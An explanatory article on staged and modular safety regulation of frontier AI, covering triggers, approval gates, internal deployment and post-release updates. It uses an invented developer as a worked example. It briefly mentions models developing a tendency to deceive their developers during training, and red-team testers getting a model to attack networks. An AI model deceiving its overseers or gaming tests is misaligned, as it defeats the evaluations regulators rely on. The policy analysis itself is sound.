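# Staged and Modular Safety Regulation for AI, with Evaluations at Milestones

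## What staged and modular regulation means

Staged regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) requires a developer to supply further evidence of safety at several points in a model's life before it may continue. Modular regulation divides the requirements into parts, so that a regulator can revise one part while the others stay in force. A fixed rule stays the same until a legislature changes it, even if the technology changes sooner. Most of the laws and proposals in this field concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Legislators use staging and modules because they have to write rules for these models before anyone can predict well what the models will be able to do.

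### Too early or too late

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in Britain, set out the underlying problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, a government can change its course easily but knows too little about the eventual harm to justify any particular control. Later the harm is plain, but firms, customers and infrastructure have grown up around the technology. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

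Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that people can correct. A mistake does little damage if someone discovers it soon and the "control cost" of putting it right is low. So he favoured small steps and several open options over one large commitment. He listed long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure as signs that a technology will be hard to correct. His cases included nuclear power and the US space shuttle. Frontier AI shows some of these signs, since developers have announced data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars. But a company can withdraw or retrain a model on its own servers far faster than a utility can replace a reactor, which leaves more room for correction than in his worst cases. Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to decide who counts as an affected party or how such people would gain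 a real say, and anyone who designs a decision point for AI has to settle both questions.

Current writing on AI describes the same dilemma. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, calls it an "evidence dilemma": early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock) concludes that governments should for now prepare to regulate by building up expert institutions, collecting information from developers, and putting key definitions where officials can update them faster than a statute. Governments would hold off on heavier obligations until the need is clear. Staged regulation goes further by writing the heavier duties into the rule at the outset and stating what evidence will bring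 them into force.

### Rules with a revision built in

Part of the method comes from "planned adaptation", an older idea in risk regulation. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) applies the term to a policy if the government commits in advance to re-evaluating it from scratch and makes a systematic effort to gather new facts in time for that review.

The three authors examined 32 US initiatives for revisiting existing rules and found only five that met both criteria. They excluded more than half at the first check because they could not confirm that the initiative had gone ahead or had changed anything of substance. Six of these were promises of a review every two, three or five years. Some agencies had changed rules without studying their effects, while others had studied the effects without changing the rules. The federal highway safety agency, for example,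 published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had adjusted a rule because of them.

The fullest example is American air quality regulation. In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for common air pollutants every five years, and it later paid for a ten-year research programme on airborne particles, timed to inform the coming reviews. The particle standard at first dealt with visible black smoke. As studies tied the damage to smaller particles, the agency moved the limit to those under 10 micrometres across and then to those under 2.5. The reviews often ran late, and several began only after lawsuits. McCray and colleagues rightly offer this as proof that the method is workable, but their survey did not measure whether adaptive rules save more lives than ordinary ones. It does suggest why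 they might, since a scheduled review gives people a reason to fund research on a question that officials would otherwise treat as closed.

Agencies rarely adopt this approach voluntarily. In both the air-quality and aviation-safety cases, the pressure came from outside the regulator. Firms worry about how to plan around a rule that may change. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* summarises a 2016 conference on the subject, where this was one of the two main questions.

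For AI, a five-year cycle would be very slow. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks a "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or rises tenfold in a year. If the trend lasted, the horizon would double more than sixteen times in a five-year review cycle. The doubling time is less uncertain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long humans need. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3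 either way.

METR estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty range is about 1.3 to 3 times, and outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even at the low end, a rule whose next review is years away is more likely to be outdated by then. The natural response is to tie reviews and duties to what models can do, with fixed dates as a backstop.

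### Stages, gates, milestones, triggers and modules

A *stage* is a period in a model's life during which one set of duties applies. A *gate* is the decision point between two stages. The developer may pass a gate only after supplying the required evidence or, in stricter versions, after a regulator has accepted that evidence. A requirement to file a report is not a gate if the developer may continue regardless of what the report contains. Project managers have long used gates. In the 1960s, NASA divided its projects into phases, and a project had to meet several criteria before it could enter the next phase. Licensing proposals use the strictest gates, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a path towards them that begins with notification of large training runs and could end with approval in advance.

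A *milestone* is a stated, checkable condition that triggers an evaluation or a change in duties. It may concern capability ("the model can break into a defended computer network without help") or safety ("the company's monitors catch 99 of 100 planted acts of sabotage"). It may coincide with a gate or fall in the middle of a stage. Some people in the industry would tie the pace of development to safety milestones. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses one such proposal, from OpenAI's chief scientist.

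A *trigger* is a measured quantity that determines whether a set of duties applies to a model or developer. A common one is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Compute is a poor guide to danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model yet to test. A *module* is a set of requirements for one risk, or for one part of a system, that a regulator can revise without changing the rest.

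Staged regulation orders duties in time, and modular regulation divides them by subject. A regime can have either without the other. The American air-quality standards are modular but not staged. Each of six pollutants has its own standard and its own scientific review, and the EPA can tighten the limit for particles without changing the one for carbon monoxide. Drug regulation is staged, because a company runs clinical trials, then the Food and Drug Administration approves the drug, and then patients are monitored. It would still be staged if all its requirements were in a single statute that Congress could amend only as a whole.

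Staging and modularity also guard against different failures. If a staged regime fixes its tests in law, regulators will keep applying them after they have stopped measuring anything useful. Under a modular regime without stages, regulators may have excellent tests but apply them only after the public has the model.

### The life of a model

Where the gates can go depends on how developers make and use a model. Bengio and colleagues describe a process that runs from data collection to updates after release, and warn that the steps often overlap.

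Pretraining uses the most computation. Over weeks or months, the developer uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips to run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model, which gradually learns the patterns in them. The result is a base model with broad knowledge. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, giving the model tasks and adjusting it to make rewarded outputs more likely. According to Kaplan, this is the stage where models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Much of the recent gain in ability has come from work after pretraining, so an evaluation of the base model alone can miss much of what the finished model will do.

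Internal deployment usually comes next. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Staff may work with a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, and may give it powers that no customer gets, such as permission to change experimental code or start training runs. Many product rules take effect when a product reaches the market, and a rule of that kind would miss this period. Without release dates to work towards, engineers can also keep retraining an internal model and connecting it to other systems, so there may be no obvious moment to stop and test. On paper, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses the problem by calling for risk assessment along the "entire model lifecycle" and for development to continue only if the risks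 are acceptable (*Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, 2025).

At release, the developer gives outsiders access to the model. It may keep the model on its own servers and sell access, or publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot take the model back. Modification continues after release through further training, new tools or links to new sources of information, none of which requires the developer to repeat pretraining. An AI model can therefore change a good deal under the same name, unlike an approved drug, whose molecule stays the same.

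### An invented regime at work

Suppose a country passes a short statute on frontier models. Either of two triggers brings a model under the statute: training that uses more than 10^26 FLOP, or a developer that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The statute sets three gates: before training, before internal deployment and before release. Two modules, one on biological weapons and one on cyberattacks, specify the evidence a developer must present at each gate. The regulator can rewrite either module without going back to parliament.

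A company called Calder plans a model called Larkspur. Calder's training method is efficient, so the run will take only 6 × 10^25 FLOP, below the compute trigger. But Calder's $3 billion research budget meets the spending trigger, so the regulation still covers Larkspur. At the training gate, Calder files a plan for the run, a forecast of the model's abilities under each module, and evidence that the weights would be hard to steal. The regulator finds the security too weak. Calder moves the run to a better-protected data centre, passes the gate a month late, and then carries out pretraining and reinforcement learning.

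Calder has to run the tests in both modules before its engineers may use the model. For biology, people without laboratory training try to plan a hazardous procedure. Half use Larkspur and half use an ordinary search engine, and the Larkspur group does no better. For cyberattacks, Larkspur breaks into 11 of 40 simulated company networks. The cyber module sets a milestone at 20, so only the lighter duties apply, and Calder begins internal deployment.

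Calder keeps training Larkspur while its engineers work with it. The next gate may be many months away, so the cyber module requires a new test every three months. In the first test, Larkspur breaks into 23 networks. Calder must now log everything the model does on company machines and cut it off from the open internet, but its obligations under the biology module stay the same.

Passing the cyber milestone has also made the requirements for release stricter. Calder must show that hired testers cannot get the public version of Larkspur to attack a network. Two of ten testers manage it within a week. Calder improves the filter that blocks such requests, a second team of ten fails, and the regulator allows the release.

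A year later, new models from several companies break into all 40 networks, so the test no longer separates strong models from much stronger ones. The regulator writes a harder test into the cyber module and leaves the triggers, the gates and the biology module unchanged.

Calder then decides to give Larkspur another round of reinforcement learning, at 4 × 10^24 FLOP. This triggers another milestone in the statute, because retraining that uses more than 5 per cent of a model's original compute sends the model back to the release gate. Five per cent of Larkspur's original compute is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so Larkspur goes back, and this time it faces the harder cyber test. If Calder had split the work into two rounds of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, neither would have exceeded the threshold, and Larkspur would not have gone back unless the statute counted the rounds together.

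## How rules decide which models and developers are covered

Larkspur, the invented model, came under its country's statute only because Calder spent more than $1 billion a year on research. If the statute had relied on a compute trigger alone, none of its gates would have applied to Larkspur. Real legislators choose among similar measures: the amount of computation used in training, the abilities a model shows in tests, and the developer's size or spending.

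California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with the first report due by January 1, 2027. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists the criteria reviewers must consider. A developer should be able to tell early, if possible before training, whether the law applies to it. The test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check the result. These criteria concern ease of administration, so a test could meet them all and still cover the wrong models.

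### Training compute

A developer can estimate training compute in advance with simple arithmetic. For a model that uses all its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on every piece of text, engineers multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then by six. If Larkspur has 500 billion parameters and learns from 20 trillion tokens, pretraining takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Reinforcement learning adds more compute, which the developer has to plan for separately.

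Two training-compute thresholds matter most in current law. Article 51(2) of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model and assess its risks. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so Calder could not have avoided coverage by splitting its retraining into two small rounds.

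Neither number marks a known point at which models become dangerous. California legislators first used 10^26 in SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says that nothing in the research literature singled out models of that size as likely to cause a catastrophe. The bill's supporters wanted a rough threshold that would cover the generation of models after GPT-4. As of early 2025, no known model had crossed it, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025).

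Many of the best models still have not crossed the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less compute than this, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter there guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models did exceed the threshold, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too.

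So most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic can still count as a "frontier developer", because one training run above 10^26 FLOP is enough. But some duties apply to each frontier model separately. For example, the National Law Review explains that a developer must publish a report by the time it deploys a frontier model. The law does not require that report for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, however capable it is. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP may still cover many of the Anthropic models that California's definition leaves out.

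Kaplan's disclosure also suggests that outsiders may have trouble checking whether a model meets a compute threshold, which matters because California wants a test they can check. He wrote that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models had typically been too high. If well-informed analysts overestimate it, a regulator without access to the company's records could easily misclassify a model.

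Even with the records, someone has to decide which computation to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several hard cases. Developers now train models partly on text written by other models, which also takes computation to produce. Training runs fail and restart from an earlier point. A model might one day keep learning while customers use it, so its training would never end. Or a developer might use a large, regulated model to discover a better design, then train a successor that stays under the threshold. If a run takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP and generating its training text took another 2 × 10^25, the model exceeds California's threshold only if the regulator adds the two figures. SB 53's definition does not mention generated text.

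Ball and Ramakrishnan expected states to answer such questions differently, so that a model might count as a frontier model in one state but not in another. This is now a practical concern because California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

A more basic weakness of training-compute thresholds is that computation used after training can also make a model stronger. In September 2024 OpenAI released early versions of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering and gives better results when it reasons for longer. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, although it was almost certainly too small for SB 1047 to cover. A company can also run dozens of small models together on one task. Each may be far below the threshold,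 and their total training compute would not show what the group can do.

### How a fixed line ages

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, objected in 2024 that compute thresholds might quickly become obsolete, and Heim and Koessler (2024) took up the point in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Ho and colleagues (2025) later estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach the same level of ability with about a sixth of the computation needed the year before.

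If some ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, then after *t* years it takes 10^26 / 6^*t*. It will take 10^25 when 6^*t* = 10, which gives *t* = ln 10 / ln 6 = 2.303 / 1.792, or about 1.3 years.

| Years after legislators set the line | Compute needed for the ability that first took 10^26 FLOP | Compute that would originally have been needed to match a new 10^26 FLOP model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
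| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^28 |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its first review is due a year later. On these figures, a developer can by then match the original 10^26 FLOP model with 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and by about April 2027 with 10^25. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the fall to 10^25 would take 2.1 years instead of 1.3, and if it improved tenfold, one year. The calculation also treats efficiency as a single number, though a new method may help more with coding than with biology.

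Legislators could index the compute threshold, as governments index pensions to prices, but they would first have to decide what to hold constant. To keep covering models of a given ability, the threshold would have to fall by about 14 per cent a month. If it started at 10^26 FLOP, it would be 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP after three years, low enough to cover small firms. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million and one of 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP costs about $640,000.

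A threshold meant to cover only the leading models should follow the largest training runs. If those tripled in size each year, the threshold would rise to 9 × 10^26 in two years, more than 300 times the constant-ability line, which would have fallen to 2.8 × 10^24 by then. People who agree that a threshold is out of date can therefore disagree about whether to raise or lower it. SB 53 calls for reviewers to keep the definition on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". That may mean lowering the number, since Kaplan's disclosure shows that some frontier models are already below it.

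Indexing a threshold also requires a reliable statistic. SB 1047 had a cost test as well as a compute test, and the bill's text, archived in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, adjusted its dollar amounts every year for inflation. This adjustment is easy because the government publishes a price index. Algorithmic efficiency has no official index. Researchers estimate it afterwards from published results, and the newest methods are trade secrets. An inflation adjustment also would not have kept SB 1047's coverage steady. As chips improve, $100 million buys more computation, so a dollar threshold rises in FLOP even as dangerous abilities cost less to develop.

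### Measured capability

A capability trigger imposes duties when a model can do a particular dangerous thing, such as help a novice make a pathogen. Capability is closer to what legislators care about than training compute is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute a more distant one.

Under a capability trigger, developers can test unfinished versions during training, but they get a firm answer on whether a model is covered only when it is complete, and further training or better tools can change that answer afterwards. A capability trigger therefore cannot by itself determine whether a developer must protect a model from theft during training. Forecasts help a little. Developers can extrapolate from smaller or older models, and Kaplan notes that pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, can be used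 to forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining.

Testing is also expensive. Calder needed volunteers for its biology trial and 40 simulated networks for its cyber test, whereas an engineer can estimate compute in an afternoon. The result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full abilities. A workable rule would have to state how much effort it assumes, such as that of a skilled team with $1 million and full access to the model, because a dangerous model can seem harmless when testers make less effort. A poorly chosen test can also make a harmless model look dangerous. For example, a model may score well on questions about pathogens but give a novice no more practical help than a textbook would.

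Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that capability should decide who comes under a law. Experts disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Some of these properties, such as a tendency to deceive developers, may emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. A capability trigger could also give companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, if they come under the law only when they find one.

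I think the incentive problem is the strongest of these objections when capability is the only trigger for coverage, but it is much weaker once another trigger makes testing compulsory.

A legislature can also penalise a developer if outsiders later find an ability that the developer should have found itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede in a note that a law might reasonably impose duties on any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities, if legislators draft it cautiously.

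### The developer's size or spending

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan would place the duties on companies. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. A company knows its budget before it trains anything, and auditors already know how to examine accounts. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need revision less often than a compute threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do. They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers.

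Supporters of regulating developers rather than individual models cite finance as a precedent. American regulators supervise banks and insurers largely as institutions, because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a sound product dangerous. Drug regulators, by contrast, approve individual products. A frontier model can keep changing after release, so it is closer to a bank's product than to a drug.

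Their stronger argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might own one model that is a very capable agent but knows little about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Regulators who look at each model separately could miss the risk of combining them. A company-wide regime also avoids arguments about when an altered model becomes a new one, since the developer can report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or running.

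A company could try to evade a spending trigger by dividing its budget among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators have long had ways of treating companies under common control as one, and that the manoeuvre would be conspicuous with so few firms involved. A subtler difficulty is that a large technology company would still have to decide which of its engineers, chips and experiments belong in the total, because their wording counts spending on models with the "express or foreseeable aim" of performing a wide range of intellectual tasks.

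Small developers with dangerous models pose a more serious problem. The efficiency gains that make a compute threshold less effective also reduce the cost of catching up, and a company spending $50 million could in time build what only a billion-dollar company can build now. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier. They argue that the leading companies would still need special oversight, and that society should invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. This is a reasonable defence of a developer trigger as one part of a regime, but some other rule has to cover dangerous models from small developers.

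The choice of financial measure also affects which developers are covered. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A research company with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell would have no revenue, so it would avoid those duties even after training a model above 10^26 FLOP. A spending test would cover it. Heim and Koessler also mention a threshold for the computing infrastructure a company possesses, which could account for the capacity to run models as well as train them.

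Many laws and bills combine triggers, and their coverage depends heavily on whether the drafters join them with "and" or "or". With "or", as in the statute that covered Larkspur, each trigger can catch cases the other misses, but the law also covers every harmless case that meets either one. With "and", the law spares more small firms, but a dangerous model can avoid coverage by failing to meet just one trigger. SB 53 uses "and" for its large developers, so a company with $20 billion in revenue would have no obligations under the law if it kept every model below 10^26 FLOP. SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, also uses "and" but sets its thresholds at 10^25 FLOP and $1 billion in yearly spending on frontier research, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*.

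### A cheap filter before a costly test

Compute and capability triggers can also work in sequence. A measure that is easy to apply first selects the models that might be dangerous, and the developer or regulator then tests only those. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* describes compute thresholds as a way to pre-select models for capability evaluations and closer attention. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* likewise treats compute, capability and risk thresholds as tools with different functions that cannot replace one another.

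Suppose developers release 300 models a year, six of them are dangerous, and a full test costs $3 million. Testing every model would cost $900 million. Testing only the 30 models above a compute threshold, including five of the dangerous ones, would cost $90 million. If the test detects 90% of the dangerous models it is used on, it would find 4.5 of the six on average. Lowering the threshold to cover 60 models, including all six dangerous ones, would double the cost to $180 million and raise the average to 5.4.

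If the filter selects a harmless model, the test can clear it, but a dangerous model that the filter leaves out won't be tested. This is a reason to set the first threshold low and keep the duties at that step light. As a compute threshold becomes outdated, fewer of the dangerous models reach the test, even if the test still works as well as before.

A developer whose model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The European Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it.

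A draft federal bill from Anthropic that circulated in Congress in October 2026 seems to follow a similar sequence. It would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). But the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). The investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the compute threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The falling price of computation supports his prediction about coverage, but the harm would depend on what a startup must do once it crosses the threshold. A short notification would cost it little, while a $3 million test would cost about a fifth of the roughly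 $14 million needed for a run of 10^25 FLOP at the chip prices assumed earlier.

Rules can instead use a developer's size to decide who is covered. The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a ballot initiative, lists measures of size that include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, and more than 500 AI employees. The company must also control AI systems above a capability threshold that a new state commission would define (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). This would spare small firms the cost of testing, but it would also exempt a small firm with a dangerous model.

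California officials have since proposed applying the most basic duties without a threshold. A state report published in November 2026 recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, along with independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under such a law, a developer could not avoid the baseline by training efficiently or staying small. The state would still need triggers to decide which companies have duties beyond the minimum, and it would have to keep the minimum affordable for a company with a handful of staff.

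## Gates from training to release and after

Once a trigger brings a model under a rule, gates determine how far the developer may take it. The strictest gates are in approval regulation, which bars a company from selling a product, and sometimes from developing it, until a regulator accepts evidence from tests. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) is the most detailed published design of this kind for frontier AI. It adapts the process the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify new types of aircraft, replacing the FAA with a hypothetical Federal AI Administration.

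### An aircraft-style certificate

A model passes through four gates between the first plans and release. At the first, the developer reports how much compute it intends to use. A project that will use less than 10^26 FLOP leaves the process. Salvador would let the regulator keep a smaller model in the process if its design is new or its expected abilities are unusual. Without that exception, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would have been small enough to leave at this gate.

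A developer above the line then applies for *training authorization* from a board of agency inspectors and independent machine-learning experts. The application describes the model's design, training data and planned uses, the compute for each kind of training, the safety measures for the run, and the security of every site that will hold the weights. The developer must also forecast the model's scores at several checkpoints (versions saved partway through training), with a tolerance range around each forecast. The board examines the forecasts most closely because they determine how much protection the run needs. If the board cannot verify the developer's reasoning, it will probably refuse authorization, and the developer cannot start training.

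Salvador expects this arrangement to encourage accurate forecasts. A high forecast means the developer must pay for security it may not need, and a low one risks a pause during the run. But a developer can gain from a low forecast if it thinks a pause is unlikely, or if the extra security would cost more than the pause.

During training, the developer tests the model at each checkpoint. Suppose Calder forecast that Larkspur would break into 2 to 5 of the 40 simulated networks a third of the way through training, and it breaks into 9. Calder must then revise its later forecasts. Since it may be that nobody can explain the surprise, Salvador does not require an explanation, but asks for either revised forecasts that turn out right or an argument that the new ability is no great cause for concern. If the revised forecasts are much higher, Calder must tighten its security to match. The board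 may pause the run if it would probably have refused authorization on the new figures.

During training, the regulator and the developer write the *certification basis*, the list of requirements that the model must meet before release. The regulator leads on the list, and the developer leads on a plan of experiments to satisfy it. The FAA's equivalent is specific enough to require that emergency lights work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA also adds special conditions for features that its standard rules do not cover, and the Airbus A380 needed 32 of them. Salvador gives the example of an AI model that turns out to be able to browse the web unaided. The regulator might then require it to obey the files that specify which parts of a website automated visitors may access.

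Joint drafting lets the regulator draw on what the developer knows, but it also lets the developer help set the tests its own model will face. The third gate opens once the regulator has verified the list, the plan and the final version of the model, and the formal tests cannot begin until then.

In the next phase, the developer runs experiments, uses the results to argue that it meets each requirement, and submits each argument as soon as it is ready. The regulator decides whether the developer has complied. It has full access to the model, including the weights, and its staff watch some experiments and repeat others, preferably without telling the developer in advance which ones they will choose.

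If the evidence for a requirement falls short, the board can ask for more. If the board decides that the model cannot meet the requirement, the developer can either change the model and repeat a large share of the tests, or narrow the planned use until the requirement no longer applies. Narrowing the use is cheaper, and a model too risky for the public might still be approved this way for a small group of customers.

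A successful developer receives a *model deployment card*, which lists the permitted uses and makes every other use illegal. The card may also require outside monitoring or an emergency shutdown procedure. It comes with instructions that require the developer, after release, to repeat capability tests as new tools appear, report harmful incidents and near misses, and admit inspectors. The agency can fine the company, or suspend or revoke the certificate. The certificate needs no regular renewal, because Salvador expects newer models to replace each certified model quickly.

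Refusal in Salvador's scheme usually means going back to fix something, which suits faults that engineers know how to repair. Avin's flow chart for the same problem, *AI Regulation*, also provides for faults that nobody yet understands. The developer first trains a small version, then scales it up in steps, and outside evaluators examine each step. If unexpected dangerous behaviour appears, the developer must stop development, report the behaviour to the regulator, publish a warning to other developers and fund research into it. Training a model in the highest risk category is a crime. The public also watches demonstrations before release and gives a view on the benefits and risks, which partly answers the question Collingridge left open about who gets a say.

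### Licensing release or licensing development

Salvador's design puts gates before both training and release, but a government could choose only one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, compares the options. Under a deployment licence, a developer may train any model it likes but needs permission to offer a new frontier model widely, and keeps that permission only while it meets the safety standards. Drug companies work under a similar rule.

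The group doubted that this would be enough for a model capable of large-scale harm. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and crowdworkers and staff use it during testing. A company might also never release the model and instead sell inventions it helped to produce. A development licence could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each large training run. It would also give regulators advance notice of new models. The United States already has similar rules in other fields. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone flies it, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

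A regulator deciding whether to grant a development licence has no trained model to test. It can judge the company's security, organisation and forecasts, but it can only guess at how the model will behave, so a gate before training is a poor place to demand proof that the model is safe. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay by David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), calls for safety guarantees at that point, along with a list of systems too risky to build. The list is feasible if officials can define its entries by design or purpose. Guaranteeing the behaviour of an untrained model is much harder, and Salvador's checkpoint forecasts are probably as close as a developer can come.

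Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences of either kind for the riskiest activities. They feared that early rules might lock in a poor understanding of the technology, and suggested subsidies so that small companies could afford to comply. Salvador would accept a regime that began with approval before release and added approval before training once models became more tempting to steal. Models have probably reached that point. In testing reported by Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos took 31 minutes to write working attack code for a known flaw in the core of Windows, an ability that would be useful to both criminals and foreign intelligence services.

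### Internal use and continued training

Both kinds of licence assume that a developer finishes a model, tests it and then uses it. In practice, engineers have to use a model to test it, and useful work can start long before the tests end. A ban on all internal use before approval would also forbid the testing that approval depends on.

Salvador treats internal use as a setting that a deployment card can permit, with requirements to suit it. A model that only trusted employees use might face fewer tests for bias. But a company could evade the gate by copying the model on the day a supervised training run ends and quietly giving the copy to its engineers, which requires no new training run. Salvador rates this obstacle to certification "deep", meaning that the regime cannot succeed without much more work on it. Secret training is rated only "shallow", because a large run needs a data centre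 and a great deal of money.

The main proposed defence is protection for whistleblowers. Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel cars with software that cut emissions during laboratory tests. When regulators found discrepancies, the company gave them technical-sounding excuses. The deception ended when an employee ignored supervisors' instructions and told the regulators what the software did.

A workable gate on internal use would first have to separate testing from use, since Kwon and Casper's definition of internal deployment could cover both. A rule could distinguish them by what the model can access. For example, it might let named testers run the model on isolated machines, but require approval before the model can edit the company's code or start training runs. The tests would have to cover the version that staff will actually have, with its tools and permissions. If engineers will use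 a helpful-only model, a good result for the filtered public version is weak evidence about the model they will use.

The regulator would also need evidence that the company can shut the model off and logs what it does, and a way to check this, such as inspections and a protected channel for employees. All of this would slow the company's own research with each new version. A lighter procedure for small updates would reduce the delay, provided the rule defined "small".

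The same question arises after release, because training continues. Salvador is stricter about changes made during review than about those made after release. If a developer fine-tunes a model while the board is reviewing it, the developer must repeat a large sample of the completed tests. If it fine-tunes a released model to fix a newly found danger, it must notify the agency and, for a significant change, repeat some of the tests, but it can keep the model on sale. The second rule is reasonable, because a safety repair should not have to wait for months. But it gives developers an incentive to put off changes until they have the certificate, and then to describe them as repairs.

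Developers also update their models more often than Salvador assumed in *Certified Safe*, which allows for a new generation every one to two years. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, followed by 5.1, and had reached 5.2 by 9 November. If each version had needed a full certificate, the company would have had little time between applications. CFG also expects AI agents that keep learning while they work, and such a system might change until its original test results no longer describe it. A regulator could use compute to measure how far a model has changed, as in the invented statute's 5 per cent rule. It could also run a short set of tests after every update and require the model to pass the gate again if any score rose by more than a stated amount. The tests would catch a small round of training with a large effect, which a compute rule would miss.

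### Different access for different users

A developer can also give different groups different versions of the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing defensive security work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through one of two verification programmes. Axios reported that OpenAI also reserves unrestricted access to its models with strong cyber abilities for vetted researchers, governments and companies.

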